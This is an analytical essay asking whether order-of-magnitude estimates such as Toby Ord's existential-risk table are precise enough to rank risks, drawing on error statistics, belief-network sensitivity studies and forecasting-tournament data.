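# Whether order-of-magnitude accuracy is enough to compare existential risks

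## The claim and the numbers it rests on

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Besides extinction, examples include a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever bring down. Money and effort spent on one of these risks cannot go to the others, so the people who work on them want to know which are the most likely.

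Estimates of existential risk are necessarily rough because they concern events that have never happened. They also span many powers of ten, from about one chance in ten for some dangers to one in a billion for others. Some writers find this range reassuring, because if one danger is a hundred thousand times likelier than another, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five will still put the two in the right order. The best-known figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk from each major threat over the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020) and asked readers to trust the numbers only to the right order of magnitude. Whether that much accuracy is enough to compare the threats is a separate question from whether the figures are correct.

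### Probabilities and powers of ten

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two meanings of a statement such as "the chance is one in a thousand". A frequentist gets a probability by counting how often something happens, as when a fair die shows a three on about one roll in six. A Bayesian treats a probability as a credence, a person's degree of belief that something will happen, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Most work on existential risk uses credences, since nobody can repeat the century many times and count the disasters. Beard and colleagues point out that the starting belief keeps much of its influence when evidence is scarce, as it is here, whereas plentiful evidence would soon outweigh it.

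An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 in 10 is as far from 1 in 100 as 1 in 100,000 is from 1 in a million. On an ordinary scale, nearly all of these risks would be bunched together near zero. The gap between two risks can be expressed as the ratio of the larger to the smaller, or as the difference between their base-10 logarithms, written d. For example, 1 in 10 is 100,000 times as large as 1 in a million. Their logarithms are −1 and −6, so d = 5.

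An estimate's error factor is the number by which one must multiply or divide it to get the right value. The log error, σ, is the standard deviation of that error in orders of magnitude. If σ = 1, about 68% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the right value. For an event that will happen once or not at all, a workable definition of "the right value" is the credence a careful person would hold after weighing all the evidence anyone could now gather.

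### Ord's table

These are the figures for the next hundred years, with the logarithms and the comparison with AI worked out from them.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Base-10 logarithm | Times smaller than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | −9 | 100,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | 100,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | 1,000 |
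| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 100 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 100 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | −1.7 | 5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | −1 | 1 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | −0.8 | |

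"Unaligned AI" means, roughly, a system that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. The four largest rows add up to nearly 19%, a little more than the total of 1 in 6. Rounding and overlap between the risks can account for the difference. The other seven rows add up to about 0.3%.

Ord's methods vary considerably from row to row. He explains some of them in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He gets the 10% AI figure by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. The first judgement draws on expert opinion. The asteroid figure starts from measurements. Astronomers put the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting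 Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, and far lower for the coming one, because they have plotted the paths of the asteroids they know. Ord needs judgement only to estimate whether humanity could deflect such an asteroid or survive the impact on stockpiled food. There is therefore no reason to expect the same error factor in every row.

Ord's figures are his best guesses of what will happen, and they also allow for the efforts he expects people to make once the dangers become hard to ignore. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total would be about 1 in 3 if the world went on mostly neglecting the dangers. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out in time. This is a sensible way to state a forecast, but it makes the table a slightly odd guide to where effort should go, since the figures already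 assume some of that effort.

Ord writes in the caption to the table in *The Precipice* that the estimates should be read as "representing the right order of magnitude" and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude on the logarithmic scale, so if "easily" means that roughly two estimates in three fall within that range, σ is about 0.5. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for such a subject, and a reader who replied to him suggested that it may come from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of at most the square root of ten, about 3.16, in either direction. If that is where the caveat comes from, it allows only for rounding and not for errors in the judgement behind the unrounded number.

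Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe". A one-in-a-million risk can be serious enough that people put on a seat belt to drive to the shops, but a one-in-ten risk is also serious, and readers couldn't tell from the word alone which he meant. He did not expect his discussion of each threat to compel readers to accept his figure, but he thought they would want to know what he believed, and he wanted them to be able to correct it. He writes that he would "love to be pinned down", unlike some people, who avoid numbers so that nobody can hold them to anything.

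Ord has not changed his estimates since 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of 4 February 2024, he reviewed four of the largest risks but gave no new numbers, because the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and "none of them have moved that far". He said that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emission paths now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon, and that nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States due to lapse. He found the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. The 2020 table puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. If the two risks were about equal then, Ord must now think nuclear war is the larger, but figures this coarse cannot show the difference.

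### From the table to priorities

The chapter that contains the table sets out to see how the risks compare and which should come first, an aim that *A critique of The Precipice* takes as its yardstick. In steps, the argument from rough numbers to priorities goes like this:

1. The estimates are roughly right: their error factors are small.
2. The gaps between the risks are larger than the errors.
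3. So the ranking stands, and the risks that look largest are the largest.
4. So the ranking can guide priorities.

Step 1 is a claim about forecasters and their methods. It depends on how much competent forecasters disagree, whether rewording a question changes their answers, whether a good record on everyday questions is evidence that they can estimate a probability like one in a million, and how anyone arrives at such a small figure. Step 2 is arithmetic, and it is the natural place to begin, because we can't judge whether an error is large until we know how much error would reverse the ranking of two risks with a given gap between them. Step 3 is a less straightforward deduction than it looks, because averaging over uncertain values can raise a risk well above its most likely value, and the top item in a list of noisy estimates is probably there partly by luck. Step 4 assumes that a larger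 risk deserves more effort, which depends on tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would remove.

On its face, step 2 does well. Without its three catch-all rows, the table lists eight specific threats, which make 28 pairs. In 21 of these pairs, one risk is more than 30 times the other. AI and asteroids are 100,000 times apart, AI and nuclear war 100 times, and engineered pandemics and nuclear war about 33 times. Nuclear war and climate change each differ from supervolcanoes and natural pandemics by a factor of exactly 10, which accounts for four more pairs. Of the remaining three pairs, two are ties and the third, AI and engineered pandemics, differs by a factor of 3. Ord says any one of his figures could easily be off by that much.

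Unfortunately, the two risks that are close together, AI and engineered pandemics, are at the top of the table. The problem gets worse when the catch-all rows are included, because AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks all lie within a factor of 5 of one another. Few people need the table to know that exploding stars are a lower priority. Someone with a career or a budget to commit is more likely to be choosing between AI and pandemics, and order-of-magnitude estimates are too imprecise to settle that choice.

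### Level and ranking

An estimator can misjudge how large two risks are and still rank them correctly. Statisticians call accuracy about the size of risks calibration and accuracy about their order discrimination. The data scientist Steven Stern (2023) applies these terms to Ord's table in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. He argues that nobody has the observations to show that Ord's probabilities are right, but that we can still use them to rank the risks. He mentions a 2022 calculation, based on the history of impacts on the moon, that puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate, which also covers comets, is 300 times higher. If the lower figure is right for asteroids and comets together, they keep their place in the ranking, far below AI, but the AI risk becomes 30 million times larger than theirs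 instead of 100,000 times.

Sources can disagree about which of two risks is larger even when one source puts them two orders of magnitude apart. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes a 2015 set by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, also for the next hundred years and for much the same outcome, the end of human life or a collapse without recovery. Their estimate for asteroids, 1.3 in a million, is close to Ord's, but their estimate for supervolcanoes, 0.3 in a million, is more than 300 times lower than his. Ord's table makes supervolcanoes 100 times more dangerous than asteroids, while Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates make asteroids about four times more dangerous than supervolcanoes, so at least one of these rankings is wrong.

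Some conclusions depend on the absolute size of the risks, not just their ranking. Dividing every estimate in the table by 17 would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the total from 1 in 6 to about 1%. If the risk per century stayed constant, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries would be about 16% at 1 in 6 and about 90% at 1%. Ord's main thesis is that the present is a short and unsustainably dangerous period, but he accepted in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that at 1% such a period could last a very long time. This is one reason Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, thinks the size of the estimates matters even to readers who already agree that the world neglects these risks.

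How much accuracy one needs depends on what the number is for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, separate three uses. Prediction, of the kind an insurer or a cost-benefit analyst relies on, needs an accurate probability. An insurer who takes a risk to be 1 in 1,000 will charge about £1,000 to cover a loss of £1 million, and if the risk is really 1 in 100, he loses an average of £9,000 per policy. Setting priorities only requires judging which catastrophe is more probable, and the insurer's mistake would not change how that risk ranks against one of 1 in a million. Coordination needs the least accuracy, because people can work together if they all accept an upper bound. Rowe and Beard also warn that a figure produced to draw attention to a problem is easy to misapply later, when assigning resources. Ord's table,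 which he offered as a statement of what he believes, is open to the same misuse.

The same researchers seem to have shifted their position on priorities. In the later paper, Beard and colleagues hold that setting priorities and trading one risk off against another require quantification. Both positions are defensible, because "priorities" covers two tasks. A ranking is enough to decide which risk comes first, but deciding how much more effort it should get requires the ratios between the risks. The ratios matter even more if effort should be proportional to the size of each risk, as Ord proposes for cases where nobody knows which is easier to reduce.

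Ord's defence of rough numbers works best when the task is only to decide whether a risk belongs among the world's priorities. He writes that a sceptic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 would not be so far from his own view, since it would not take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other, and the risk would be a key global priority at either figure. That seems right. But if the sceptic's figure replaces Ord's in the table and the other rows stay the same, AI drops from first place to fourth, behind engineered pandemics and both of the large catch-all rows, though its risk is still ten times that of nuclear war.

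## How big a gap must be for the ranking to survive error

### The worst case

Suppose each of two estimates may be wrong by a factor of up to k, in either direction. The worst case for the ranking is that the larger estimate is k times too high and the smaller one is k times too low. Correcting both errors divides the ratio between the estimates by k², so the ranking is safe only if that ratio exceeds k². In logarithms, d must exceed 2 log₁₀ k. The ratio must therefore exceed 9 for k = 3, 100 for k = 10, and 10,000 for k = 100.

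Ord puts nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000. If nuclear war is three times less likely than he thinks and supervolcanoes are three times more likely, the figures become 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 3,333, and nuclear war is still slightly more likely. If both errors are a factor of 10, the ranking reverses.

If each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the order is safe in all but the three closest of the 28 pairs of specific threats in Ord's table. If the factor is 10, 15 pairs are safe. Four more, including AI and nuclear war, have a ratio of exactly 100, so the worst case would make the two risks equal. If the factor is 100, only eight pairs are safe, and the smaller risk in each is exploding stars or asteroids.

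The ranking of two risks holds if each estimate is off by a factor smaller than the square root of the ratio between them. This limit is about 316 for AI and asteroids, 10 for AI and nuclear war, nearly 6 for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and only 1.7 for AI and engineered pandemics.

If the two estimates have different error factors, the ratio between the estimates has to exceed the product of those factors. If the asteroid figure is accurate to within a factor of 10, the AI figure could be almost 10,000 times too high and AI would still rank above asteroids. A single bad estimate can also reverse a ranking. If Pamlin and Armstrong's much lower figure for supervolcanoes is right, Ord is wrong to rank supervolcanoes above asteroids, even if his asteroid figure is correct.

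The k² rule requires a maximum possible error, which nobody can supply for a judgement about AI. It also doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. That case requires two large errors in the wrong directions, which should be fairly rare.

### The chance of a reversal

A more informative approach is to treat the errors as random. Suppose that the error in each estimate, measured in orders of magnitude, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the two errors are independent. The estimated gap is then the true gap d plus the difference between the errors. Variances of independent errors add, so this difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. The ranking reverses when the difference falls below −d, and the chance of that is

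Φ(−d / (σ√2)).

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations from its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. For a tenfold gap, d = 1. If σ = 0.48, the base-10 logarithm of 3, then σ√2 is 0.68, the gap is 1.47 standard deviations, and Φ(−1.47) is about 7%.

| True gap | Pair with this gap in Ord's table | σ = 0.48 (factor of 3) | σ = 1 (factor of 10) | σ = 2 (factor of 100) |
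|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | AI and engineered pandemics | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| 10 times | Nuclear war and supervolcanoes | 7% | 24% | 36% |
| 100 times | AI and nuclear war | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 1,000 times | AI and supervolcanoes | under 0.01% | 2% | 14% |
| 100,000 times | AI and asteroids | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 4% |

The chance of a reversal depends only on the ratio of d to σ, so it is 24% in all three cases where the gap equals the log error. To reduce it to 5%, the gap must be about 2.3 times the log error. The ratio between the two risks must then be 13 if σ = 0.48, about 210 if σ = 1, and about 45,000 if σ = 2.

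A hundredfold gap just meets the k² rule for k = 10, yet the table shows an 8% chance of reversal at σ = 1. They differ because the rule treats a factor of 10 as the maximum error in an estimate, while at σ = 1 about a third of estimates are off by more than that.

The formula also applies to the whole list. Suppose Ord's ratios are exactly right and someone else makes new estimates for the eight threats. Of the 26 pairs that are not ties, that person would on average put about 0.5 in the wrong order if σ = 0.48, two if σ = 1, and nearly five if σ = 2. Ord's caveat about a factor of 3 corresponds to σ = 0.48, but σ should be based on how widely forecasters' answers actually vary.

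The formula takes the true gap between two risks and gives the chance that error reverses their order. A reader of *The Precipice* sees only an estimated gap and wants to know the chance that the true order is the opposite. These two chances are equal only if the reader beforehand thought every size of gap, in either direction, equally likely. A reader who expected most gaps to be small should shrink the estimated gap towards zero and trust the ranking less than the table implies.

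### Shared errors and separate errors

So far the errors have been independent, but one person's estimates often share a source of error. Ord may be too gloomy in general, or he may underestimate how well survivors would rebuild after any catastrophe. An error that multiplies both risks by the same factor leaves their ratio alone. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

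σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

The spread of the difference is σ√2 at ρ = 0, as in the earlier formula, and falls to zero at ρ = 1, where the ranking can't reverse. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.75, the spread is the same as for independent errors with σ = 1, and the chance of reversing a hundredfold gap is 8%, down from 24% at ρ = 0. Correlation between the errors is the best argument for trusting a ranking more than the figures behind it.

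The correlation can also be negative. If someone first settles on a total risk and then divides it among the threats, giving too much to one leaves too little for the others. At ρ = −0.5 the spread rises to σ√3, and the ranking is less reliable than with independent errors.

Errors specific to one risk do not cancel when two risks are compared. A mistake about how often supervolcanoes erupt, for example, would not also appear in an estimate of AI risk. The two estimates rest on different evidence and arguments, so there is no reason to expect their errors to be equal in size or in the same direction.

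In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well people rank risks whose true frequencies are known. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. The true ratios ranged from 1.25 to about 100,000. People were generally right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but there were startling exceptions. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, yet only 37% of the students and 45% of the League members ranked the two correctly. Infectious hepatitis killed 46 times as many people as whooping cough, and 88% of the students and 91% of the League members ranked that pair correctly.

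Random error cannot explain the lightning result, because the formula never gives a reversal chance above 50%, however large σ is, and 63% of the students got this pair wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished two biases. People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which narrows the gaps between estimates but would not by itself change their order. They also overestimated particular causes relative to others that were just as common, and this second bias reverses rankings. People who were told about the biases still could not correct for them. A specialist on catastrophes should know more about the subject than these lay people did, but has usually spent years on one danger and only read about the rest, which can easily produce errors specific to one risk.

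The assumption of normal errors also fails near the top of Ord's table. A probability cannot exceed 1, so his 1 in 10 for AI can be at most ten times too low, but it could be a thousand times too high. With σ = 1, a bell curve centred on 1 in 10 would put 16% of its area above a probability of 1. The usual remedy is to apply the error to the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Multiplying the odds of a 1-in-10 risk by ten gives a probability of 53%, and dividing them by ten gives 1.1%. For small risks the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the correction makes almost no difference lower down the table.

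This ceiling limits only how much a risk can be underestimated, so it does not guarantee AI's place in the ranking. If AI risk has been greatly overestimated, the true risk could be lower than that of nuclear war.

### Tests with coarse and noisy probabilities

In the 1990s, computer scientists studied how rough a probability can be before it leads to wrong conclusions. They were building belief networks, which are programs that link possible causes, such as diseases, to effects, such as symptoms. Given what a user observes, the program works out the most likely cause. A large network needs thousands of probabilities, many of them estimated by experts, and the researchers wanted to avoid spending months on refinements that would not change the conclusions.

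The kappa calculus is the most drastic simplification, since it keeps only orders of magnitude. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised it as a theory of how beliefs change, and Darwiche and Goldszmidt (1994), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, turned it into a procedure for ordinary probabilities. One chooses a small number ε and replaces each probability p with the whole number κ for which ε^(κ+1) < p ≤ ε^κ. With ε = 0.1, a probability above 1 in 10 gets κ = 0, and one above 1 in 100 and up to 1 in 10 gets κ = 1. The κ of "A or B" is the smaller of their two values, and the κ of a sequence of events is the sum of the values for its steps.

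In Ord's table, this gives κ = 1 to AI, engineered pandemics and the two large catch-all rows. Nuclear war and climate change get 3, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics 4, asteroids 6 and stellar explosions 9. This preserves Ord's ranking except for the four-way tie at the top, but it understates the total. The smallest κ in the list is 1, so the calculus makes the combined risk no more than 1 in 10, whereas Ord's total is 1 in 6. Several risks of the same order of magnitude can add up to the next order, and a method that keeps only the smallest κ does not capture this.

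Darwiche and Goldszmidt tested the calculus on a network for diagnosing why a car will not start. For eight sets of observations, they compared its ordering of six faults with the ordering from full probabilities. With ε = 0.2, the orderings agreed every time, apart from ties. With the coarser ε = 0.02, the two most likely faults swapped places in three of the eight cases. The strength of each belief matched less well than the orderings did.

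Their analysis also identified a weakness in long chains of reasoning. Suppose each event in a chain has an 80% chance if the previous one happened and a 20% chance if it did not. If the starting event happened, the event five links later has a 46% chance of not happening. With ε = 0.2, however, the κ for its not happening is still 1, as it was after one link, which implies a chance of at most 20%. Small rounding errors at each step add up to a serious one, and the same could happen in an estimate of existential risk that depends on several uncertain steps.

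Henrion, Provan and colleagues (1994), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, ran a larger test on a similar car network, with 116 cases and ε = 0.1. Orders of magnitude did as well as full numbers when the faults had an average starting probability of up to about 3%, but much worse at averages of 9% and 21%. This was one small network, so the threshold may not carry over to other subjects. Still, the worse results at higher probabilities are a concern for Ord's table, because its four largest rows average nearly 5% and are the hardest to put in order.

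In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) kept the full numerical probabilities in three networks for liver and bile disease, but added normally distributed random errors to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, with σ = 1, 2 or 3. Even at σ = 1, a typical error turns a probability of 80% into 98% or 29%. Yet the average probability that each network gave to the right diagnosis fell surprisingly little.

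Part of the explanation is the scoring method, which averages the probability a network gives to the truth. Suppose a patient with certain symptoms has a 70% chance of a disease. One program always answers 70%, while another answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both give the truth an average probability of 58%, so they get the same score even though the second program is erratic. The other part is that, with enough test results, the probabilities of most diagnoses end up close to 0% or 100%, where even a large change in the odds hardly alters the probability.

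Networks are less robust when judged by which item they rank first. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued for judging networks by the order of the most likely causes, and found that some networks for diagnosing aircraft systems were more sensitive than people had believed. Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on another liver-disease network. The average probability of the right diagnosis again changed little, but in individual patients the errors changed which disease ranked first. The same study found that diagnostic accuracy in eight medical networks fell as the errors grew, and that only errors below about σ = 0.2, a factor of 1.6 in the odds, did little harm.

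Errors reduced accuracy far more in an earlier experiment. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson (1990) added errors directly to the probabilities in a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut correct diagnoses from 98.3% to 70.7%, and a standard deviation of 0.25 cut them to 36.7%. The contrast with the liver networks is smaller than it looks, because an added error of 0.05 can be very large relative to a small probability. It changes a probability of 0.5 by only a tenth, but it multiplies a probability of 0.001 by 51, which is well over an order of magnitude.

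Even the favourable results may not apply to rare catastrophes. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues warned that prediction could be more sensitive to error than diagnosis, and their random errors did not imitate the systematic biases of human judgement. They also generated their test cases from the original network, which guaranteed that its list of diseases and symptoms was correct. We can't assume that a list of existential risks is correct.

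*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) proves that changing a single yes-or-no probability in a Bayesian network shifts the log-odds of any conclusion by no more than it shifts the log-odds of that input. A tenfold change in an input's odds can therefore lower the probability of a diagnosis from 99% to about 91% at worst, and a doctor would probably still treat the patient the same way. But the same change can raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, which is enough to change a ranking.

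A tenfold error in the starting odds of an event always produces a tenfold error in its final odds. In medicine, a few decisive test results can bring the probability of a diagnosis so close to certainty that this error hardly matters. There is little evidence that strong about existential risks, and their final probabilities stay small enough that they are also off by about a factor of ten.

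## How much forecasters disagree and how wording moves their answers

The chance that error reverses a ranking depends on σ. Nobody can measure σ directly, because nobody knows the correct probabilities, but researchers can ask many well-informed people for the same probabilities and see how much their answers differ.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the forecasts of 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had been accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a year or two. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

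Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what other teams had concluded. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the incentives to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for 80,000 Hours. Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. This gives people a reason to take the questions seriously, but it rewards them for knowing what others think, whether or not they also understand the risk.

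The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's figures. The expert column has the AI specialists' median for AI and the nuclear specialists' median for nuclear war.

| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by the superforecasters' |
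|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% | | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 1.4 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0018% | | 6 |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 2.3 |
| All risks together | 17% | 1% | 6% | 17 |

Ord estimates that AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it is only five times as dangerous. Their ratios of nuclear war to natural causes are closer, at 10 for Ord and 17 for the superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, concluded that Ord and the superforecasters agree on both ratios, with AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war and nuclear war about ten times as dangerous as natural causes. Her conclusion fits the second ratio fairly well but not the first.

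The disagreement over engineered pandemics is worse. Ord thinks they are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential. The superforecasters reversed that order, putting nuclear war at seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The pandemic figures are somewhat weaker evidence than the rest because the organisers asked for them only in a survey after the tournament, as the institute's funders worried about publicising dangerous information.

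The numbers in the last column range from 1.4 to 330, whereas they would be about the same in every row if Ord were simply gloomier than the superforecasters. Across the five separate risks, their base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1. If Ord and the superforecasters contribute equally to that spread, each has a log error of about 0.7, a factor of 5, on top of any general gloom or optimism. With errors that large, a hundredfold gap between two risks would reverse about 2% of the time and a tenfold gap about 15%. Five rows are too few for a precise estimate, and these percentages are probably too low for a comparison between two individuals, because a group's median is steadier than one person's answer.

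The superforecasters' own ranking also depends on the date and the severity of the outcome. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to be the cause by 2100 (4% against 2.1%). These answers don't contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes and periods. A ranking of risks has to specify both before it can be judged right or wrong.

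The AI forecasts are also old. Participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060.

### The spread within each group

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero.

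Answers of zero are hard to handle here because zero has no logarithm. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reports seven zeros among 163 answers on AI and ten among 161 on nuclear war, most of them from superforecasters. A literal zero would mean that no evidence could change the person's mind, so most are probably very small numbers that people rounded down. One can replace the zeros with an arbitrary tiny figure, such as one in a quadrillion, or leave them out, but leaving them out makes the forecasters seem to agree more than they did.

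A single extreme answer can make the highest estimate 100 billion times the lowest, so the middle 90% of answers is a better guide. With zeros left out and the risk expressed per year, *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* puts the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th at 489,000 for AI, 5,760 for nuclear war and 66,500 for natural causes other than disease. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, that range covers 3.3 standard deviations, so σ is about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI, 1.1 for nuclear war and 1.5 for natural causes. The factor of 3 in Ord's caption corresponds to a σ of 0.48.

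If the spread among participants is a fair measure of their errors, the difference between one randomly chosen participant's AI estimate and another's nuclear estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.1 orders of magnitude. Two such estimates would rank the risks in the wrong order about 17% of the time if the true gap were hundredfold. If it were fivefold, they would do so about 37% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

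Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one of his favourite findings was how closely superforecasters and experts agreed about natural causes, where people can start from the record of past impacts and eruptions. The two groups' medians are almost identical, but forecasts within both groups varied widely, and individuals differed by a factor of tens of thousands.

AI experts disagreed less about the distant future than about the near future. All but two of the 29 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. For 2030, their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so experts who think a risk is large have little room to differ upwards, while those who think it is tiny can give ever smaller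 numbers. If so, people can go most wrong on the smallest risks in a table like Ord's, which are supposed to be safely below the largest.

Forecasters also disagreed widely on a more concrete question. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million.

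titotal suggests several reasons why people differ so much. Someone who has to guess the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than 10,000 and less than a few billion, which limits the possible error. A probability of extinction has no such lower limit. Another reason is a mistaken kind of humility. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

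Long chains of reasoning add to the spread. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the product was too low. Even without that mistake, multiplying four probabilities that are each typically off by a factor of 2, independently of the others, gives a result that is typically off by a factor of 4.

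Groupthink, also on titotal's list, narrows the spread instead. If a respected thinker says 5% and others defer to that figure, the group will seem to agree even if 5% is badly wrong. The XPT was vulnerable to this. The background material for the nuclear question listed Ord's 1 in 1,000 among earlier estimates, so the superforecasters' 0.074% does not independently confirm it. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and Ord is prominent in that movement.

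### What happened when the wording changed

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. The organisers then asked the same people again in a different format. They first listed ten events with known probabilities, such as tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

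The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Both drops are larger than the 100,000-fold difference between AI and asteroids in Ord's table.

At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the experiment does not show which. Asking for percentages may lead people to give numbers between 1 and 100, since hardly anyone sees a figure like 0.00001% in daily life. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and gave a 15% chance of human extinction. But a list that includes lightning and presidents may lead people to give very small numbers. In follow-up work the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people simply chose the lowest number that remained. They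 may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case the number they chose is a poor measure of how unlikely they thought the event was.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the two by giving one group the lightning example as a percentage and another the "1 in X" format with only fairly common events. Until somebody does this, it would be premature to attribute the whole drop to either change.

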